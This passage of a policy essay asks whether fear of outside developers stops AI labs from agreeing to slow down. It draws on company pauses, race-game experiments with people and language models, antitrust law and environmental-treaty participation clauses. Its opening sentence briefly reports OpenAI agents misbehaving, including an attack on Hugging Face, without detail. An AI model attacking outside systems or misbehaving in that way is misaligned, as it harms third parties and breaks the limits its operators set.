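OpenAI may have had little choice but to pause after the attack on Hugging Face and other misbehaviour by its agents, and Parrack describes some of its pauses as forced. Releasing another model that misbehaved could have cost it more in lawsuits and lost customers than a few weeks' delay. Pausing may therefore have been more profitable, in which case it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would weigh safety against a rival's gains.

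Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because no incident prompted it. The company put off its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

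Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese labs. Anthropic accepted the delay nine months after abandoning its promise to pause alone, so its written policy was a poor guide to its conduct.

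Anthropic has also accepted smaller costs over a longer period. Since mid-2025 it has run classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models and that not every competitor had adopted them. He wanted government rules because he worried that companies might remove the classifiers to save money.

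Anthropic's positions on waiting periods suggest that it is more worried about losing ground to OpenAI and Google than to DeepSeek. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law covering all frontier developers in the United States. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts alone, even though an American law would still not require labs in China to wait.

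This inference assumes that Amodei's proposal is sincere. Asking Congress for a rule is much easier than obeying one, and he might expect export controls to offset any gains by Chinese labs. Even so, he is not making Chinese participation a condition.

All these steps were small compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. A company with a six-month lead would keep most of it after a six-week delay, but a complete pause of a year would leave it six months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that companies will sometimes hold back briefly while others race, but neither has held back long enough to test whether an outsider would overtake it.

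The White House Accord is even weaker evidence. Its signatories did not wait for Chinese labs, Amazon or Microsoft to join, but the accord sets no limit on the pace of development, so signing it gave outsiders almost nothing to exploit.

### Races in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the rules and can observe every decision. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

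In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

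The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who race by always choosing Unsafe can expect 61 points each in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

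Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each player's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that players tended to copy each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

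The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one of the two full statistical models, each step a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The effect in the other model was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients were slightly in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

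These patterns came from an exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation in a new sample. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution against treating them as causal, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before. The setback in their game hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

The game is limited as evidence for the argument from outsiders mainly because it has only two players and no way to make an agreement. The copying shows how one unsafe competitor can make another less careful, but that competitor could equally be a partner that cheats or an outsider that never joined.

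*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) added more players, but they were language models. It compared 420 of their sequences of play in the same two-player game with 340 from the human experiment. It uses the same human data, and Fernández Domingos and Han are among its co-authors, so it does not independently confirm their results.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's Gemini models. Each model tended to keep to a few patterns of play, whereas the human players showed all eleven the researchers identified.

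Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models:

| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 players | With 4 players | With 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of rivals grew. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so Pham and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of group size. In two-player games, telling a model to be more or less willing to take risks could change its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the results are a poor guide to how executives would behave.

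Pham and colleagues also tested how well a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

Researchers could test the argument from outsiders directly by letting two of three human players make a binding promise to choose Safe while the third remained free, and varying how far behind the third player started. If the two players promised readily when the third was absent or far behind, but refused when the third was close, that would show that fear of an outsider had stopped them from agreeing.

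### Distrust, profit, politics and antitrust law

The leading American companies might have failed to agree even without outsiders, because the prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes between Anthropic and OpenAI does not depend on a third party. If embedded evaluators confirmed that both companies were keeping to a limit and they still would not extend it, distrust between them would be a less convincing explanation.

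Another possible reason is money, since a company that needs investors to believe in rapid growth has an incentive to avoid binding limits even if every competitor would accept them. Martin notes that both companies were preparing in September to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI shares fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. Karpf points out in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "very concerned" about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

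However, investors did not punish Anthropic for deciding to delay training. According to the Reuters report that Parekh cites, its shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the news, after briefly falling below their $83 offer price the week before. Investors may have considered a six-week delay too short to matter, or welcomed the promise of a safer product. One morning's trading cannot show how they would react to a year-long slowdown.

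Opposition from the White House is harder to separate from fear of outsiders, because Trump's argument is largely about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made a similar case in September and praised the president's instincts. An outsider can therefore stop an agreement by frightening the government whose permission or help the companies need, even if the companies themselves are not afraid. But some motives for opposition don't depend on China. Trump also wants the industry to grow, and Amodei wrote in January that the trillions of dollars to be made from AI made even simple measures hard to pass.

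Antitrust law could also prevent an agreement among companies that trust each other and don't fear outsiders. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that courts might treat a joint pause as an agreement of this kind, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

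A court might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. A society of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would harm many people who had never done business with them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits that state governments could bring even if federal officials approved of the agreement.

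The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, the risk is small. It is greatest if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhat lower if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must pause. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring all frontier developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

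OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back alone, but no group of companies has agreed to do so together. Antitrust law explains this pattern better than fear of outsiders does. A company that pauses alone is exposed to every rival, while companies that pause together are exposed only to those outside the agreement. If fear of outsiders were the main obstacle, joint pauses should be easier to accept than solitary ones. Distrust could also explain the pattern, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes but might feel bound by a joint one after its partner had cheated.

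There may also have been no proposed agreement precise enough for companies to reject. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Companies can support the idea while disagreeing about whether to limit compute, capability or the use of AI in research. They might not discover how much they fear outsiders until they have to choose a specific numerical limit.

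The evidence does not yet show how much each obstacle is to blame for the lack of agreements, because all of them have been present at once. The obstacles also make it easy for executives to call for a slowdown, since they can do so without expecting to have to obey limits soon. A new law could change that by allowing companies to agree on a specific limit on how fast they develop AI. If evaluators could verify compliance and the companies still refused because Chinese labs had not joined, that would be the first clear case of outsiders stopping an agreement.

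## How environmental treaties deal with countries that stay out

AI companies have not yet negotiated a limit that outsiders could exploit, but governments have faced this problem with environmental treaties for decades. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit, including those that cut nothing. No court can force a state to join a treaty, or to stay in one after giving proper notice of withdrawal. Even so, governments had concluded more than 140 multilateral environmental treaties by the early 1990s, according to a report by the economist Scott Barrett for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization.

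Almost all environmental treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a stated number or share of countries has joined. Economists have worked out when such a clause should help, and there is evidence from several treaties.

### Agreements that no one has to enforce

A treaty without an outside enforcer has to be self-enforcing. Economists still mostly use the approach of two papers, Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Their test for whether a treaty is self-enforcing comes from the study of cartels, where a producer that stays out benefits from the high prices that members maintain by producing less.

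The test has two parts. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. For identical parties, let *M*(*k*) be what each member gets when there are *k* members, and *O*(*k*) what each outsider gets. The agreement is stable if

*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) and *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1)

In a later survey, *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) distinguish stability from profitability. Profitability requires only that members do better than they would with no agreement. A profitable agreement can easily be unstable, because a party that prefers it to no agreement may prefer even more to stay out while the others carry it out.

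In an example with invented numbers, each of ten parties loses 3.5 if it restrains itself, and its restraint gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1. A party that restrained itself alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so none does. If *k* parties agree to restrain themselves, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

Three members would each lose half a point by carrying out their agreement, so they would not do it. Four members would get 0.5 each, and the six outsiders would get 4 each. If one of the four left, the other three would give up and everyone would get nothing, so no member gains by leaving. No outsider gains by joining either, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. Four is therefore the stable size, since any member of a group of five could leave and get 4 while the other four carried on.

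If all ten held back, each would get 6.5, for a total of 65, whereas the stable agreement yields only 26. Even that agreement might never form, because one party's signature changes nothing when nobody else has joined.

In Barrett's example in the FAO report, ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each gets a payoff of 3,800 without a treaty and 20,000 if all of them cooperate fully. The stable treaty has three members, each of which cuts three times as much as an outsider. Each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200, and the treaty achieves only about 12% of the gain possible from full cooperation. If a member leaves, the remaining members cut less, which hurts the country that left. But in a treaty with four or more members, that loss is smaller than what the country saves by cutting less itself, so larger treaties are not stable.

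Barrett's best-known finding is that when many countries share a problem, most of them will sign only if full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately. The ten-party example shows the same pattern when the cost of restraint changes:

| Cost of restraint to each party | Stable number of members | Gain to each party if all ten cooperated | Share of the possible gain achieved |
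|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

In a model with ten parties, all ten sign when restraint costs each of them 9.5, because the other nine would abandon restraint if any one left. But they gain little more than if the agreement had failed. When restraint costs 1.5, any two parties gain by holding back even if the rest do not, so two sign and the other eight stay out. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most benefit. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that an agreement, on AI or anything else, requires much of its signatories.

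The exact numbers depend on the model. Karp and Simon note that almost all research on this kind of game assumes particular formulas for costs and benefits. Barrett tried four sets of formulas, and the stable treaty included anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects to Barrett's assumption that members act first and outsiders respond, which is hard to justify if the countries are identical. The order makes no difference in the ten-party example, because an outsider there gains by not holding back, whatever the others do.

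Most of these models also allow only one agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco review models that allow several and conclude that governments should probably aim for two or more. In the ten-party example, two agreements of four would restrain eight parties and give each member 4.5. If a member left, its own group would collapse and it would get only 4, from the other group's restraint, so it would stay. One agreement among American companies and another among Chinese labs would have this form.

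### A threshold of ten, and a threshold of eight

Under a minimum-participation clause, one country's ratification can determine whether all the others have to act. If a treaty needs ten ratifications, the first nine countries to ratify have no obligations under it until a tenth does, and then all ten are bound at once.

If the ten parties in the example set their threshold at ten, each one is pivotal, meaning the agreement takes effect only if that party joins. Each party gets 6.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it no longer gains by free riding.

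But each party now also has a veto, and can refuse to sign until the others offer it something. The other nine would together lose 58.5 if the agreement failed, so they could give a holdout a great deal and still be better off than with no agreement. If several parties try this at once, their demands may exceed what the agreement is worth.

A threshold of ten also depends on a threat that the signatories may not want to carry out. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine are supposed to do nothing, but they could get 5.5 each by dropping the clause and holding back anyway. The tenth party can foresee this and stay out, hoping to collect 9. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, concludes that such a threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually end up with more members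 than their clauses require, and once that happens no single member decides whether the treaty takes effect. The clause may then serve mainly to coordinate countries that already want to join.

With a threshold of eight, no single country can block the agreement. It takes effect with eight members, who get 4.5 each, while the two outsiders get 8 each. If the countries believe the agreement would lapse with fewer than eight members, none of the eight will leave. Neither outsider will join, because a ninth member would get only 5.5. But every country would prefer to be one of the two outsiders, and there are 45 possible pairs.

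If the parties drew lots to decide who joins, each could expect 5.2 on average. If they decide separately, without knowing what the others will do, each joins with a probability of about 83% in the equilibrium where all behave alike. Fewer than eight then join about a quarter of the time, and the average falls to 4.3. That is still more than the 4 an outsider gets without the clause, when four parties sign.

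This comparison helps explain why countries accept such clauses even when they hope to free ride. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models a negotiation in which countries set the threshold, decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. They end up with a partial agreement sustained by a binding threshold, and even countries that do not intend to sign often support the rule. In the ten-party example, a future outsider gets 8 under a threshold of eight and only 4 without one, so it has reason to vote for a clause that constrains the other parties.

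Climate negotiators seem to understand these incentives. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates from around the world about a future climate treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership. Those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters, and those from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for the treaty to take effect without them. Delegates who prefer a threshold that can be met without their own country may want to free ride, but they may also fear giving a few large countries a veto.

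### Choosing a threshold in the laboratory

Laboratory games can separate the effect of a minimum-participation clause from everything else in a negotiation. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had 72 people play 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. A contribution cost a player 10 points and gave everyone in the group, including the contributor, 4.5 points on average. The players first voted on how many had to join before any member had to pay. Each then decided whether to join, while the screen showed a running count of the others' decisions.

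Half of the groups did best when all six members joined, because every contribution counted. These groups chose a participation threshold of six in 72% of rounds, and when they did, all six members joined 95% of the time. Overall, they earned 87.5% of the possible points, compared with between 22% and about 60% in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no participation threshold.

In the other half of the groups, only the first three contributions brought any return, so the best outcome was for three players to contribute and three to free ride. These groups adopted a threshold of three 59 times, but the agreement formed only 28 times. In 18 of the 31 failures, a player who had voted for the threshold then refused to join when the agreement could not form without them.

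Refusing cost these players money, since even a member of a group of three would have gained 3.5 points on average. McEvoy and colleagues think some of them disliked inequality enough to reject a profitable deal under which free riders would profit more. The same motive could lead an AI executive to refuse a limit that is good for the company because a rival outside the agreement would do even better, although that refusal could also reflect a reasonable fear of the rival.

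Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, imposed the participation threshold instead of letting players choose it. They put 196 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Each player had 20 points a round to keep or contribute, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four players. Members of an agreement had to contribute all their points. Some groups needed all four players for an agreement, and others needed three. The remaining groups first tried for an agreement of all four and could settle for three if that failed.

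| Rule | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average contribution per player, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four first, then three | 53% | 12.4 |

Agreements did not form significantly more often under the weak rule, even though it needs fewer signatures. Contributions were significantly higher under the strict rule, because it left nobody out. Under the weak rule, players were less likely to join if their group had formed an agreement of three in the previous round. Even so, groups regularly accepted one free rider, so Gerber and colleagues see less aversion to inequality in their results than McEvoy and colleagues do.

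Both experiments support requiring everyone to join when everyone's contribution matters. But the games left out both of the main weaknesses of a unanimous threshold. The software applied the clause automatically, so players could not go ahead without a holdout, as nine of ten real signatories might. Players also could not demand payment for their consent.

### Montreal, Kyoto, Paris and the test ban

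The history of four treaties shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Concluded | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | 16 February 2005 |
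| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | 4 November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states named in an annex | September 1996 | Not in force |

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, met its threshold for entering into force within 16 months. The demanding part of the threshold was the share of consumption that ratifying countries had to account for, because a few industrial economies used most of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The threshold cannot explain this, because it stopped affecting countries' decisions once the treaty was in force. The IPCC assessment gives the protocol's limits on trade with outsiders and its funding for developing countries as the widely accepted reasons.

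Kyoto's clause accidentally gave Russia a veto. The protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, and the United States had produced about 36% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, the remaining countries accounted for about 64%, above the 55% they needed to bring it into force. But Russia's share was about 17%, and without Russia they would have had only 47%.

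Russia used its position to win concessions. At Marrakesh in November 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and the protocol took effect three months later, more than seven years after its adoption.

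Russia was a holdout in the strict sense, because it had little to lose from the Kyoto Protocol itself. Its emissions had fallen steeply when Soviet industry collapsed, so it could meet its target without any new effort and sell its spare allowances to others. It gained from waiting because of the treaty's threshold for entering into force. If the United States had joined, the others could have met that threshold without Russia, and Russia's participation would have been worth much less.

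Barrett argued in a 2000 article, written when only 22 parties had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, that the negotiators should have asked which obligations they could enforce before they bargained over targets. He warned that the protocol might never take effect, or might not last if it did. It took effect, but the United States never joined and Canada left in 2012.

Canada's departure points to a difference between these treaties and the models, in which an agreement lapses whenever its membership falls below the threshold. In law, a treaty remains in force even if its membership later falls below the number it needed to start, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Suppose that eight of the ten parties have brought their agreement into force. A member that now leaves can expect the other seven to remain bound, so it gets 7 instead of 4.5. The clause therefore helps the parties to start together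 but does not deter them from leaving later. They could add a rule ending the agreement whenever membership drops too low, but then any of the eight could end it by leaving.

The Paris Agreement took effect less than 11 months after its adoption. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of world emissions, both joined in September 2016, and other countries quickly supplied the rest of the share needed for it to take effect. The agreement was easy to join because each country sets its own target. Barrett had long before described the weakness of such consensus treaties, which is that every country takes part but free rides by doing too little. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout.

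The test-ban treaty shows the risk of requiring ratification by too many specific states. It cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. India, one of the 44, announced in 1996 that it would not sign and objected to a clause that made its consent a condition. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, which brought the number of holdouts among the 44 to nine. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty still has no binding force.

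Russia held out on Kyoto to bargain over a treaty it wanted, but most of the missing states had other reasons to stay out. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017. The clause let states that wanted to keep the option of testing stop the full treaty from becoming legally binding on the rest.

Still, the ban has had some effect without being in force. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2024, and an international network of sensors monitors for others. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site under the treaty until all 44 states have ratified it. AI developers could likewise hold back informally while waiting for a missing signature, but they might have to do so without the inspections that would let them trust one another.

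Unanimity can work in a smaller group. McEvoy and colleagues note that the convention protecting the north-east Atlantic required all 13 of its parties to ratify it and has been in force since 1998. Barrett argues that regional problems are easier to solve because fewer countries share them and neighbours deal with one another often. The number of leading AI developers is closer to the Atlantic convention's 13 parties than to the test-ban treaty's 44 countries, but the rivalry between the United States and China is more like the politics of nuclear weapons.

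### When outsiders take the members' position

Countries outside a climate treaty may attract some of the members' industry, but they rarely threaten to overtake them in a contest for global power. An AI developer outside an agreement might, and this changes the ten-party example. Suppose each outsider also costs every member 1 through lost customers, staff and lead. With *k* members there are 10 − *k* outsiders, so a member now gets

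*k* − 3.5 − (10 − *k*) = 2*k* − 13.5

In a group of four, each member would lose 5.5, and in a group of six, each would lose 1.5. The smallest workable group therefore rises from four members to seven, who get 0.5 each. The three outsiders each get 7, plus whatever advantage they take from the members. If each outsider reduced every member's payoff by 2, the smallest workable group would be eight. If the reduction were more than 5.5, all ten countries would have to join.

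Lost position therefore makes an agreement harder to start. It also makes members care more about each newcomer, because each one now improves every existing member's result by 2 instead of 1.

The same loss makes a minimum-participation clause more credible. In the original example with a threshold of eight, seven signatories who failed to find an eighth would be tempted to go ahead anyway, because they would get 3.5 each. With the loss, they would get only 0.5 each, and six signatories would be better off abandoning the agreement. A reluctant eighth party therefore has more reason to believe that it cannot free ride.

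Losing position to outsiders would also make separate agreements, such as a Chinese one and an American one, depend on each other. In the original example, two groups of four could each survive the other's collapse. With the loss of position included, if one group collapsed, the other's members would face six outsiders and lose 5.5 each, so they would give up too.

This arithmetic unrealistically counts all outsiders equally. A start-up with one data centre does the members almost no harm, while an outsider six months behind the leaders might harm them more than all the others combined. Kyoto's negotiators dealt with unequal emitters by counting emissions as well as signatures, which gave Russia its veto.

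### If one reckless developer is enough

In the ten-party example, each party's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. This assumption suits climate change, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, but it suits AI less well if a single developer could cause a catastrophe.

Economists call the other extreme a weakest-link problem, in which the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, give the classic example of dykes, where water comes in at the lowest point however high the neighbours have built. They also mention containing an epidemic and keeping a network intact. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that an AI firm that stops alone makes nobody safer.

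Suppose that each of the ten parties still loses 3.5 by holding back, but everyone gains 10 if all ten hold back and nothing if even one does not. If only nine hold back, they lose 3.5 each and gain nothing. But once nine have committed, the tenth gets a net 6.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so no party has a reason to free ride on the others.

The parties can still fail. If each expects another to refuse, each does best to refuse too, and none restrains itself. A minimum-participation clause set at ten suits this problem well. It lets each party sign without risking a loss of 3.5 for nothing, and the threat to drop the agreement if anyone refuses is credible, because nine signatories would have no reason to go ahead alone. But a holdout's veto is also at its strongest here, since the others cannot redesign the agreement to work without the holdout.

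AI probably lies between these extremes. Suppose each developer that races has the same independent chance *h* of causing a catastrophe that ruins all ten. If *n* of them race, the chance that everyone survives is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Let survival be worth 100 to each developer, and let restraint reduce its payoff by 10.

| Chance that each racing developer causes a catastrophe | Survival if ten race | If five race | If one races | When it pays a developer to hold back |
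|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 77% | 95% | Never |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 80% | Once six others do |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% | 50% | Once seven others do |

If each developer that doesn't hold back has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the risks are nearly additive. All ten developers would be much better off if everyone held back, but doing so would lower the last developer's payoff by 10 and reduce the danger by only five percentage points, so it prefers to free ride. At 50%, five developers holding back achieve almost nothing, while the last of the ten to do so raises the chance of survival from one half to certainty. At 20%, there is a tipping point at six developers, after which each of the remaining four gains by holding back too.

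A wide agreement therefore looks more likely here than in the climate models, but only if every developer agrees about the danger and wants only to survive, and neither condition is safe to assume. The last developer still racing would have the frontier to itself. If that were worth 30 to it, it would no longer stop at a 20% chance of catastrophe, though it would at 50%.

Developers also disagree about how dangerous their own work is. A developer that puts its chance of causing a catastrophe at 5% will not give up 10 to avoid it, even if the other nine think the true figure is 50% and have already stopped. The last developer outside the agreement is likely to be the one that worries least, and under weakest-link conditions its judgement determines how safe everyone is.

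Caparrós and Finus find that differences of this kind prevent cooperation unless the parties can pay one another. With well-designed payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. In this case, the unworried developer expects to gain 5 from restraint that costs it 10, so a payment of a little over 5 would win its consent. The other nine could split that payment for less than 1 each, and they believe the developer's consent would raise each one's chance of survival by 50 percentage points.

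## A minimum-participation clause for AI developers

A minimum-participation clause would let AI developers promise restraint without the risk of holding back alone. Companies have already made offers that depend on what their rivals do, but they have not specified how many developers must join, by when, or who would decide whether the conditions have been met.

### Offers that depend on other developers

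Anthropic made the plainest offer in *When AI builds itself*, an article about recursive self-improvement published on 4 June 2026. The company expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. It thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not specify any of these itself. It could pause alone immediately, but expected this to do little except change which company was leading.

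Goldstein points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's discussion, although a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing. The condition about several countries is hard to meet without Chinese labs, since most developers near the frontier outside the United States are Chinese.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman wanted every frontier lab to commit to these limits and argued that cautious labs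 would fall behind without shared rules. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the underlying scheme a week earlier. Labs would commit not to cross common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but objected to relying on Pachocki's preferred measure.

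A May 2026 proposal would ask researchers, rather than their employers, to pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough colleagues across the frontier labs had pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Researchers would first be surveyed about what terms they might accept, and a website would then show how many people at each company had signed, without naming the companies. The risk would be large for some signatories, such as foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs over the walkout.

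The idea of a joint pause predates all of these offers. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research, and other developers, once notified, would pause related work. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The paper considered four versions, in which developers pause under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share a single auditor, or obey a law.

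| Proposal | Who must take part | What triggers the duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | The others verifiably slow down or stop | Not specified |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Every frontier lab | A model reaches an agreed limit before safeguards are adequate | Not specified |
| Researchers' pledge, May 2026 | Enough researchers across the frontier labs | The number of pledges reaches a total still to be chosen | Whoever runs the count |
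| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Participating developers, or all developers under a law | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, one auditor or the state, depending on the version |

An agreement needs two kinds of trigger, which the proposals mix. A participation trigger determines when the agreement starts to bind anybody, while a danger trigger determines when a developer already bound by it must stop. OpenAI's limits and Alaga and Schuett's failed tests are danger triggers. The researchers' head count is a participation trigger, and so is Anthropic's condition, although nobody could be certain when its "at or near the frontier" requirement had been met.

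### Why every company can wait for the others

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announce that they will slow down once the other two have. All three may be sincere and still do nothing, because each sees two rivals working at full speed. If all three had already slowed down, the same commitments would keep them slow. The offers are consistent with either outcome, and the companies start from the worse one.

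Vague wording about which developers must take part makes the wait longer. If Anthropic counts Moonshot as near the frontier and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI and Google could slow down while Anthropic kept waiting for Moonshot. OpenAI might then speed up again, because it wants every frontier lab to take part and Anthropic would not have slowed down.

One company could end the wait by going first. In September, Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next is a small step of this kind, and Amodei said it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

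Larger steps are a gamble. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 20 to each company, and a company that slows down alone loses 10. If *p* is the chance that the others follow, the expected value of going first is 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

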